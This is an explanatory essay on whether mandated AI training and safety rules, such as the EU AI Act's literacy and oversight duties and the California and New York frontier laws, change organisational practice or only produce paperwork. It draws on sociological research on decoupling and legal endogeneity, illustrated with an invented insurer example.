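# Mandated AI Training and Safety Policies: When They Change Practice and When They Produce Paperwork

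## What the AI rules require and what would count as ceremony

Several governments now regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the organisations that build or use it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to know its risks. California requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

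Rules like these affect AI only through people. Someone has to read the law, write a policy and arrange a course, and then other people, often in a different department, have to change how they work. Sometimes they do, but sometimes the organisation files the policy, staff click through the course, and work carries on as before. Organisational sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. For anyone who drafts, enforces or works under the new AI rules, the question is when a duty to train or to publish changes conduct and when it only produces records.

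### From the legal text to the audit

A duty starts as legal text. People inside the firm decide what the text requires of them, then produce documents and training to match. If staff apply these, daily practice changes, and if the change is the right one, it leads to a result such as fewer wrong decisions. Finally, an auditor or a public authority checks the firm. They can examine any of the earlier stages, and documents are the easiest to inspect.

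A hypothetical insurer with 500 staff uses an AI system that reads incoming claims and recommends paying or refusing each one. A human claims handler makes the decision. To meet the literacy duty, the insurer buys an online course, and its log shows that 490 employees (98%) finished it. This log is a completion record, which shows who took a course but doesn't measure what they learned or later did. The insurer also adopts a written policy that requires the handler to open the original file and check the system's recommendation against it before refusing a claim.

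The insurer first had to work out which duties it has. The AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. The insurer is a deployer. All deployers have the literacy duty, but the human oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. In insurance, according to EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, the high-risk uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. The law firm William Fry reads draft European Commission guidelines the same way and says that a system that only manages claims is not high-risk. Yet IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, groups the routing of insurance claims with the ranking of job applicants when it warns firms against approving a system without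 scrutiny because it is "just a chatbot".

Under the draft guidelines' reading, the AI Act's oversight articles don't apply to the insurer, but the literacy duty does. The insurer also remains subject to insurance law, which EIOPA interprets as covering record-keeping and human oversight for AI. Under the stricter reading, it has much more to do. Whoever writes the firm's classification note therefore decides how much of the Act applies, at least until an authority disagrees. IAPP observes that most teams have opinions on the matter, but few have an approved written decision. When many firms read a vague text the same way, their reading can become the accepted one. In this process, called legal endogeneity, the organisations that a law regulates come to define what complying with it means.

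### What can lie behind the 98%

Suppose the insurer's claims system wrongly recommends refusal in 60 of every 1,000 claims, and handlers caught 15 of those errors before the course. (Both the insurer and the numbers are invented.) If the course and the policy work, handlers might now catch 45. Several things could prevent that improvement.

The insurer could have run no course, written no policy and kept no log. This is open non-compliance, and it is the easiest failure to find because an inspector who asks for the required records gets none.

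Alternatively, the handlers ignore the policy. Each has a daily target for closing claims, and opening the original file takes ten minutes, so they accept the recommendation and move on. They still catch 15 errors. The insurer has a policy–practice gap, meaning it has adopted a rule that its staff do not follow in their daily work.

The handlers may instead follow the policy, opening every file and ticking every box, but still catch 15 errors because they see the system's recommendation first and it influences how they read the file. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong is called automation bias. The insurer then has a means–ends gap, in which people follow the rule but it does not produce the intended result.

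The completion rate is 98% in both of the last two cases, and it would also be 98% if the policy worked. Counting the errors that handlers catch would show that something is wrong, but not which gap the insurer has. To find that out, someone has to check whether the handlers opened the files. More time per claim and closer supervision might fix a policy–practice gap, but they would not fix a means–ends gap, where handlers already follow the policy. In that case the check itself needs to be redesigned, for instance by having handlers judge the file before seeing the recommendation.

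Ceremonial compliance means meeting a legal duty with records and structures that leave the regulated conduct or its results unchanged. It can arise from either gap. The insurer complies ceremonially if the log and the policy satisfy the literacy duty but 45 wrong refusals in every 1,000 claims still go out. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The compliance manager may think the course is excellent, and the handlers may have enjoyed it. Ceremonial compliance can also be temporary, because a rule that a firm first adopted for show can later come to govern the work, which is called recoupling.

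### The duties as of December 2026

The table covers the main rules that are in force or have a fixed starting date.

| Rule | Applies from | Who has the duty | What the organisation must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures that support staff's AI literacy, suited to their knowledge and to the use |
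| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight, design) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (human oversight, use) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months |
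| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Providers of models that serve many different tasks | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data; for the riskiest models, also evaluations, safeguards and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, and conduct that follows it |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file with the state |
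| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools in hiring or promotion | An independent bias audit from the past year, a public summary of it and notices to candidates |

The EU changed the AI Act's dates in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whose preamble attributes a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected to late technical standards and late national preparations. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that, under the new date, the requirements apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A life insurer that buys a pricing system in 2026 and never substantially modifies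 it may therefore never have to account for its human oversight under the Act.

The two American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They define a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and that a new office in the state's financial regulator has opened registration for developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted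 a frontier law.

### Result, effort and documentation

Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which is an obligation to reach a stated outcome, from a duty of effort, which is an obligation to take steps towards it. A haulier who agrees to deliver a piano has a duty of result. A surgeon has a duty of effort, so she must treat the patient carefully but does not break the contract merely because the patient fails to recover. Much AI regulation adds a duty of documentation, which is an obligation to write, keep, publish or hand over a record.

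What counts as proof depends on which of these duties the law imposes. If the insurer had to keep wrongful refusals below 20 in every 1,000 claims, only a count of wrongful refusals would prove compliance, and its completion record would be irrelevant. If it only had to keep a training log, the log would be sufficient proof. Under a duty of effort, the log is evidence, of uncertain weight, that the insurer took a step. Ceremonial compliance is therefore easiest where the law requires documents and hardest where it requires results. Under a true duty of result, the same paperwork could hide a breach for a while, but it could not amount to compliance.

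Article 4 imposes a duty of effort. According to the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers must "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people on whom they use it. An insurer that gives the same forty-minute video to its receptionists and its claims handlers has taken a measure, but it would struggle to explain how the video reflects any of those things. A supervisor who wanted to look past the 98% could start by asking for that explanation.

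The oversight articles are harder to sort. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, a result that a provider's design either achieves or does not. But for automation bias, it requires only that the system be provided to the deployer in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency. People can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, so a firm could comply with this clause and still have a means–ends gap.

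The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A certificate can show that overseers were trained, but to establish their competence and authority, somebody would have to test them or look for cases in which they overruled the machine and the decision stood. IAPP reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Article 26 itself partly accepts governance structures as proof for financial institutions, which automatically fulfil the Act's basic duty to monitor the system if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

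The American framework laws cover both documentation and conduct, but they give the company unusual influence over its own obligations because it writes the framework it must follow. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both say that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That failure will be far easier to prove if the framework promises a particular test before release than if it promises appropriate care.

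Duties of result do not suit every AI rule. The RAISE Act concerns catastrophes in which a frontier model contributes to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. If the Act only required developers to avoid such events, an authority could establish a breach only after a disaster. Results also have many causes. An insurer's wrongful refusals might fall because its supplier improved the model, even if its claims handlers were as inattentive as ever. Proving compliance also costs money, which is one reason EU legislators softened the literacy duty in 2026. Duties of effort and documentation are often the only ones that an authority can enforce before harm occurs, but a firm can fulfil them without changing much.

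### What the records are good for

Paperwork still has a use, because an authority cannot sit beside every claims handler or watch every safety test, and without records it would have to take the firm's word. The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems for this purpose, and the documentation must contain what authorities need "to assess the compliance of the AI system". A provider who decides that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk must document that assessment before selling the system, so there is a record to contest if the classification is wrong. The preamble to the 2026 amendment adds that national authorities should be able to request the assessment.

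California's legislators made a similar case for SB 53, finding that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A published commitment also gives employees, journalists and prosecutors something definite to compare a developer's behaviour against. The New York law strengthens that comparison by prohibiting materially false statements about compliance with the framework and requiring developers who redact a published document to keep the full version for five years.

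An outsider can learn much more about what staff do from some records than from others. Staff produce a completion record or an organisational chart to show compliance, and can do so without anyone handling a claim. The logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep come from the system as people use it. If the insurer's software records when a handler opens a file and when the handler overrules a recommendation, six months of those logs would show a gap between policy and practice that the training log could not.

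## Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their rules because outsiders expect to see them, then keep those rules separate from daily work because following them closely would disrupt it. If the insurer's logs showed that its handlers rarely opened the original file, this could explain why, without assuming lazy staff or a cynical compliance department.

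### From outside pressure to good faith

Meyer and Rowan wanted to know why organisations have so many formal policies, departments and procedures if these often fail to guide what people do. Scholars at the time mostly assumed that organisations had them because they coordinate complicated work, but field researchers kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody carried out.

Meyer and Rowan begin with pressure from outside the organisation. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence all shape what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking their effect on the work. An organisation that meets them looks legitimate, so officials, lenders and job applicants trust it. One that doesn't risks charges of negligence and may face higher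 insurance premiums and legal liability. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from such charges even if nobody enforces it. Powerful organisations also help to shape the expectations, a point that the sociologist Lauren Edelman later developed for employment law.

This pressure does harm when a general rule does not suit the particular case, as when a mandated curriculum does not suit the pupils in the room. Outside demands also contradict one another. The insurer's compliance department wants every file opened before a claim is refused, while its operations department wants claims closed by the end of the day.

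An organisation faced with a rule that doesn't fit its work could refuse it, but it would lose support and might struggle to prove that its own way works better. It could conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they would soon lose faith in it. It could admit that the rule doesn't fit, which would discredit both the rule and the organisation. It could also promise reform, but that would concede that its present arrangements are wrong. Adopting the rule on paper and leaving the work unchanged avoids all these problems, as long as nobody checks closely whether the rule is followed.

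The organisation therefore discourages scrutiny, and the inspections it still holds become ceremonial. Managers delegate work to professionals with little oversight. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures that might embarrass them. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, define their job as treating patients and try to ignore cure rates.

This arrangement depends on trust. Colleagues assume that everyone else is doing their job, and they overlook anomalies. Accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies do the same, accepting credentials at face value because they prefer a stable relationship to constant inspection. Meyer and Rowan argue that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in their organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, so an organisation can ignore its own rules and still do good work.

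The theory also predicts that the gap between rules and work will be widest in organisations whose output is hard to judge, because they can survive on credentials. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, so car manufacturers have to keep their rules and their work aligned. A high school graduate is harder to discredit, and staff training in AI looks more like schooling than car manufacture in this respect.

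Meyer and Rowan did not test their propositions. They also did not explain why one organisation follows its rule while another under the same pressure does not.

### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied this question in large American corporations, where the gap between adopting a policy and using it can be measured. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which reward a chief executive with shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over several years. A company could adopt such a plan and then award nothing under it.

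Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives but used them little or not at all, especially if the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use the plans to tie pay to shareholders' interests, while later ones seemed to want the appearance of doing so. A legal mandate also makes reluctant organisations adopt a rule, so it may lead a larger share of adopters to comply only for show than a voluntary trend does.

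*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied 408 companies and the executive incentive plans they adopted between 1985 and 1991. In 52% of adoptions, the company announced no awards under the plan. Every company that made awards did so when it adopted the plan, so unused plans were not put to use later. The stock market still reacted favourably to the unused plans, and companies that had them became less likely to make changes that would have given the board more control, such as separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The unused plans therefore did some harm by taking the place of reforms that might have worked.

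*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined share buybacks, in which a company repurchases its own shares, returning spare cash to shareholders instead of leaving it for executives to spend. A buyback plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when it will buy them. The 412 companies studied adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a plan outstanding, a company bought only 9% of the shares available under it.

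Companies carried out less of their share buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. The measure of power included how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unused, which suggests that directors passed on what they had learned there, that a company could do this without being penalised. A company that had left its own executive pay plan unused tended to neglect its buyback plan too. Companies also bought back less when pension funds and other institutional investors held larger stakes, although such investors might be expected to watch more closely.

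Zajac and Westphal later found that investors kept welcoming buyback announcements despite growing evidence that many companies were not carrying them out, according to Kellogg Insight (2008), a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

These findings add self-interest to Meyer and Rowan's account, in which organisations keep rules separate from their work to protect that work. Westphal and Zajac's chief executives also do it to protect their own freedom to spend. The studies are correlational, and the plans differed from legal duties. They were voluntary, nobody could fine a company for neglecting one, and carrying them out depended on a few people at the top, whereas a rule about checking claims depends on hundreds of handlers. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how many firms will comply ceremonially with AI rules. The incentive is more likely to carry over, because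 a firm has little reason to do more than announce a policy if its audience rewards the announcement and never checks.

### What closer scrutiny changes

Outsiders can respond by checking whether organisations follow their policies, and they have done so far more since the 1980s, particularly in Britain and North America. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, connect the growth of auditing with a general loss of trust in organisations. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that such pressure makes organisations follow their policies but leaves a different problem, which they consider more common and more consequential. An auditor can usually see an activity more easily than its effect, so the organisation performs the activity thoroughly whether or not it helps, and a means–ends gap replaces the policy–practice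 gap.

Bromley and Powell predict that when organisations monitor activities whose link to results is unclear, they become more complex internally, reform themselves continually, and divert resources from their core goals. The insurer might open an AI literacy office, redesign its course every year because nobody can show that the last one worked, and have its best handlers fill in forms during hours they once spent on difficult claims.

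Ramoglou and colleagues found something similar at an international development charity. Donors wanted evidence that it managed their money rationally, so its British head office began to count "beneficiaries" across all projects. Staff in the Asian office had been good at small pilot projects designed for local conditions, but they began to repeat existing projects that added to the count. They avoided advocacy work because its beneficiaries were hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that health improved. The director for Asia said it was a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us."

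It is less certain that means–ends gaps have become the more common problem. Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of 'Decoupling'*, tracked company practices in four European countries that had strengthened the legal protection of minority shareholders, and found a policy–practice gap but no means–ends gap. He also reports that Guillén and Capron, studying the same kind of law, found that stronger protection led to more developed stock markets, where Bromley and Powell's argument might have suggested little effect. Shareholder protection is a favourable case, however, because investors can measure the size of a stock market, while nobody has a comparable measure of AI literacy. Schnyder adds that the "ends" in this literature sometimes mean a company's core task and sometimes an economic outcome, which makes the prediction hard to test.

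The two gaps can also exist in the same organisation. For *Lost in Translation*, Voxted, Kappel and Hasle conducted 88 interviews about workplace safety in four large Greenlandic companies. Top managers declared safety a high priority but communicated it vaguely and monitored it less strictly than economic performance. Local managers and workers were unsure what to do and went through superficial activities that had no relevant outcome. Closer monitoring of the shop floor would not have made the policy clearer to them. Voxted and colleagues see a policy–practice gap at the top and a means–ends gap on the shop floor, although they use the second term loosely to include measures that staff carry out only in a weakened form.

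### Wijen's trade-off

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that curing one gap can make the other worse. His cases are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, whose labels tell shoppers about conditions on distant farms that they cannot see for themselves. The argument has five steps:

1. In some fields, which Wijen calls opaque, outsiders have difficulty seeing what organisations do, tracing causes and measuring results.
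2. Organisations in such fields often fail to comply, because they overlook what matters, don't know which practices work, or can pretend without getting caught.
3. Rule-makers can overcome this with concrete and uniform rules, strong incentives backed by monitoring, and standard "best practices" that they teach to everyone.
4. The underlying problems have many tangled causes and differ from place to place, so a uniform rule will fit some situations badly and may shift a problem elsewhere.
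5. Strict rules also deprive people on the spot of the freedom to reach the same goal by another route.

If all five hold, the measures that make organisations comply can also make them less likely to achieve the goal, while looser rules make it easier to pretend to comply. Fixing one problem can therefore worsen the other, but an organisation can have both at once.

Fairtrade bans child labour, but farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing the ban could reduce a poor family's income and the children's chances of going to school. Fairtrade also required small farmers to join cooperatives. The same critics said this strengthened the local cocoa bosses who were already exploiting the farmers. In each case, a farmer could follow the rule fully and end up further from its goal.

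The first step needs qualification, because organisations create some of the opacity themselves. Meyer and Rowan's hospitals could have looked at their cure rates. The insurer could have a second handler review a random sample of refusals from scratch and count the errors, which would make its results visible without prescribing how anyone should work. Wijen's trade-off applies fully only to results that nobody can measure at a reasonable cost, which may include the prevention of a rare catastrophe.

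Concrete rules could plausibly raise compliance, but they aren't enough on their own. Buyback plans gave an exact number of shares, and companies still ignored them. Wijen pairs clear rules with incentives and monitoring, and he concedes that auditors often lack expertise, visit at predictable times and have conflicts of interest. Where auditing is that weak, a stricter rule could produce better records without closing either gap.

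The evidence for the fourth and fifth steps is thinner. The farmers described a risk, but nobody in Wijen's account measured whether school attendance changed. He also cites research on sustainability standards in general, in which some studies found benefits and others found little effect or even harm. We would expect such mixed findings if strict rules misfire, but also if many firms cheat. Separating the two explanations would require comparing strict and loose versions of the same standard among firms that actually comply.

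Wijen's argument suggests that strict uniform rules can hinder their own goals where causes are complex and circumstances vary. A uniform rule to keep logs for six months is probably harmless, but a rule to open the original file before every refusal is riskier. At ten minutes a file, a handler with twelve refusals a day would spend two hours on this, some of it on claims that the customer's policy plainly excludes, and would have less time for doubtful claims. Wijen thinks rule-makers can reduce the trade-off, but not remove it, by designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging organisations to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing separate standards for special circumstances.

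### Faking, muddling through and playing along

Much of the research so far treats the gap between policy and practice as something that an organisation, or someone powerful in it, wants. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, questioned this after analysing 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies that faced similar pressure to act responsibly. Some managers were faking. They knew much more than outsiders did and chose what to implement according to their own interests. Other companies were muddling through. Outsiders made incompatible demands, managers disagreed about how to interpret them, and different parts of the company responded differently, which produced a gap that nobody had planned.

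The buyback studies point to faking, since the gap between policy and practice widened with the power of the person who benefited from it, while the Greenlandic companies look more like muddling through. A regulator can make faking harder by giving outsiders more information, but this does little for a company whose managers cannot agree on what the rule requires. For example, an insurer whose lawyers and operations managers disagree about whether its claims system is high-risk could easily fail to follow its own policy without anyone intending it.

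Policymakers may not always want the rule followed either. Ramoglou and colleagues describe an "institutional game" in which policymakers promote a practice, such as a new reporting metric, while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. The policymaker satisfies the public, and the organisation keeps working as before. The game depends on a shared background that lets organisations recognise this expectation. Organisations without that background may take the practice seriously and damage their own work. On this reading, the charity's mistake was to take its beneficiary count seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that policymakers explain openly what they expect and why.

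They limit the argument to accounting and auditing practices that turn organisational life into numbers. They exclude commitments such as human rights and environmental protection, which they think organisations must endorse on moral grounds. On these terms, the game could include a duty to log training hours but not a duty to prevent serious harm. The theory is also hard to test, because an unspoken expectation leaves no record. A firm that acts on such an expectation takes a risk, because the official who drafted the rule may have expected only ceremonial compliance, but a different official will enforce it, perhaps after an accident.

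Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, give a more hopeful account of corporate social responsibility (CSR). They argue that announcing ideals a company hasn't yet reached may be useful, because the announcement shapes what its managers think they ought to do and gives employees and critics a standard to hold them to. If the public punished every difference between words and deeds as hypocrisy, companies would promise only what they already do.

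Their argument is theoretical, and the executive pay plans fit it poorly. Companies used those plans to publicly declare a respectable aim, yet the unused plans stayed unused and made other reforms less likely. Investors could have pressed the companies to do what they had said, but were content with the announcement. Declared aims probably change practice only when somebody inside or outside the organisation keeps asking about them.

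### How a ceremonial rule comes to govern the work

Recoupling has been studied less than decoupling, but two detailed cases show how it can happen. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban US elementary school. The school had long accepted accountability in principle, while its teachers ran their classrooms largely as they liked. A new principal then took accountability literally and began to monitor their work. Their teaching came to match the rules, but they lost their sense of how to do their jobs and what to expect from one another. They described the result as turmoil and organised against her.

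In the government agency that Tilcsik (2010) studied in *From Ritual to Reality*, practice came to match official policy more gradually and without anyone intending it. The agency, in a post-communist country, had officially adopted a formal method of allocating its budget, but senior staff still divided the money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who could produce the paperwork the method required. These newcomers believed in the method, and as their numbers and influence grew, they began to use it for real decisions.

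Both are studies of single public bodies, so they don't show how often recoupling occurs, but they suggest that time alone is not enough. In both places, practice changed after people arrived who believed in the rule and had some power over the work. The companies with unused pay plans had no such newcomers in charge, and the person best placed to revive a plan was often the chief executive whose pay it would have put at risk. Recoupling also closes only the gap between policy and practice. The principal enforced the rules on the school's teachers, but that didn't establish that their pupils learned more.

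## How compliance professionals and vendors settle what a vague law requires

Someone has to turn a vague law into offices, forms and training courses before anyone can follow it. Legislators often leave this work to personnel managers, lawyers, consultants and software companies, and over time judges and regulators may adopt their version as the meaning of the law. Lauren Edelman developed the theory of this process, called legal endogeneity, from the history of American employment law.

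### From an ambiguous statute to proof in court

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, but it did not define discrimination or tell employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers then proposed antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures as ways to stay out of court. As these spread, people came to expect them of any decent employer.

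Edelman (2016) gives each of these steps a chapter in her book *Working Law*, followed by one on the "managerialization of law", in which managers restate the law's aims in terms of running a business. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how those aims can be lost. Once managers had turned antidiscrimination into "diversity", they could extend the idea to differences in dress style and treat racism as a personality conflict between two employees. Finally, in court, the employer's lawyer points to structures such as the grievance procedure, and the judge takes them as a sign that the employer does not discriminate.

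In the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation departs from a rule that outsiders still hold. Legal endogeneity goes further because the outsiders' rule changes too. If inspectors come to believe that AI literacy means completing a course, they will find that the insurer with the 98% completion rate complies, however many wrong refusals its handlers let through.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, identifies three factors that contribute to the process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for firms. All three apply to the AI literacy duty. It sets no required level of literacy, there is no agreed way to measure literacy, and many firms sell advice and courses on the duty.

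Only some of these structures work, which becomes a problem when a judge gives them all the same credit. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements that held employers to goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

### How often judges accepted the structures

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, such as harassment policies and formal evaluations. They coded a judge as deferring if the opinion used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Even a brief examination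 kept an opinion out of this category, so the count of deference is conservative.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* is a clear example of deference. An employee who accused her supervisor of harassment pointed out that company policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor. The court acknowledged this but ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, the court instead examined how the company had applied its policy. The company said that its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her.

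Judges deferred more often over time. District court judges, who hear cases first, deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, which hear appeals, the researchers found no deference before 1980 but found it in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Employees also lost more often when judges deferred. In the statistical model that Krieger and colleagues fitted to the same opinions, each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. An employee with an otherwise even chance would win about one time in four. A structure the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so a policy helped the employer nearly as much when the judge had not examined it.

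Krieger and colleagues cannot rule out from written opinions that judges who had already decided for the employer cited its policy only to justify the decision, but they give reasons to doubt that this explains the whole association. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It was also just as strong when employers in intentional discrimination cases asked for judgment without a trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. They suspect that a formal policy works as a mental shortcut, making the employer look rational and fair before the judge has weighed the evidence.

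Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees lacked clout and when the ruling depended on something judges could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Human oversight of AI is hard to judge for the same reason, because nobody can see whether a claims handler thought about a file or only opened it.

Compared with American employment law, the AI Act may make it harder in one way and easier in another for firms to comply only on paper. Public authorities enforce the Act, and they can demand system logs that an employee suing alone might struggle to get. But the Act itself prescribes training and documentation, whereas the Civil Rights Act prohibited a kind of conduct and left employers to work out how to comply. For some duties, training and documentation are what the AI Act requires, so a firm that has them doesn't need a judge to accept them as compliance.

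### Two accounts of the privacy office

Edelman argues that vagueness lets employers' interpretations enter the law. Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that it can also strengthen the people inside a firm who take the law seriously. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. American law prohibited "unfair or deceptive" practices without spelling out what that meant for personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, kept bringing cases that extended the meaning. The officers said this uncertainty gave them influence. A board could not use a checklist to predict the next case, so the company needed someone who could anticipate it, and that person gained access to senior managers and a say in product decisions. When Bamberger and Mulligan extended their interviews to Europe, they found similarly influential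 officers in Germany, but officers in France and Spain had a narrower role centred on meeting specific legal requirements.

Ari Waldman, a law professor who credits Bamberger and Mulligan with opening up the subject, studied employees at lower levels of the organisation. Waldman (2018) argued that privacy must be a priority for the people who do design work, above all engineers. Many of those he interviewed thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting their data, and had little contact with the privacy office.

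Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) then applied legal endogeneity to privacy law and added the companies that sell compliance software. His evidence included interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, as well as product demonstrations. He concluded that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections", a line that Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quoted before his article appeared. On his account, companies avoid large and painful changes by setting up processes that demonstrate compliance, and the legal system helps by leaving much of the enforcement to them.

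Vendors can sell software that sends out an assessment form, reminds people to complete it and stores the answers. It is much harder to write software that decides whether a company should collect the data at all. A firm that relies on software for compliance will therefore tend to cover the parts of the law that software can handle, and if enough firms buy the same product, people can start to treat those parts as the whole law.

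Both accounts can be accurate because they describe different people. A privacy officer can influence the board while an engineer at the same company has never met her. Neither sample was random, and Bamberger and Mulligan chose leaders, so their interviews show what a privacy office can become more than what it usually is. Both projects also relied heavily on people's descriptions of their own work, and neither measured what happened to users' data.

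Researchers disagree about whether lawmakers should leave a law vague and trust professionals inside the firm to interpret it. Waldman, in *Industry Unbound*, asks whether the GDPR's reliance on in-house professionals works. That probably depends on how actively the regulator enforces the law. When a regulator keeps bringing cases, a vendor's standard product soon goes out of date and the firm needs someone with judgement, but when it is silent for years, the vendor's checklist is the only interpretation available. The comparison between countries fits this explanation but cannot establish it, because Germany and Spain differ in much besides their privacy regulators. If the explanation is right, it is bad news for the AI literacy duty, which firms had to interpret from February 2025, long before there was much enforcement to learn from.

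### What became routine in AI companies, and what stayed weak

Companies call their work on making AI systems fair, explainable and safe "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of the people who do this work. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. The review contains evidence for both views of the privacy office.

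Much of the work has become routine. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for bias, and those who had often did so after a public scandal or because one colleague cared. Studies since 2023 describe specialist staff, in-house procedures for fairness testing, review boards and mandatory checklists. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Part of the change may reflect who was available to interview, since later studies could recruit specialists whose jobs had not existed before. But Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also thought that companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

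More than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise for it, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 describe tools and guidelines as too abstract to use. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to justify the model. Others tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. These people followed a procedure without achieving its purpose, which is a means–ends gap, and a certificate of completed fairness testing would hide it.

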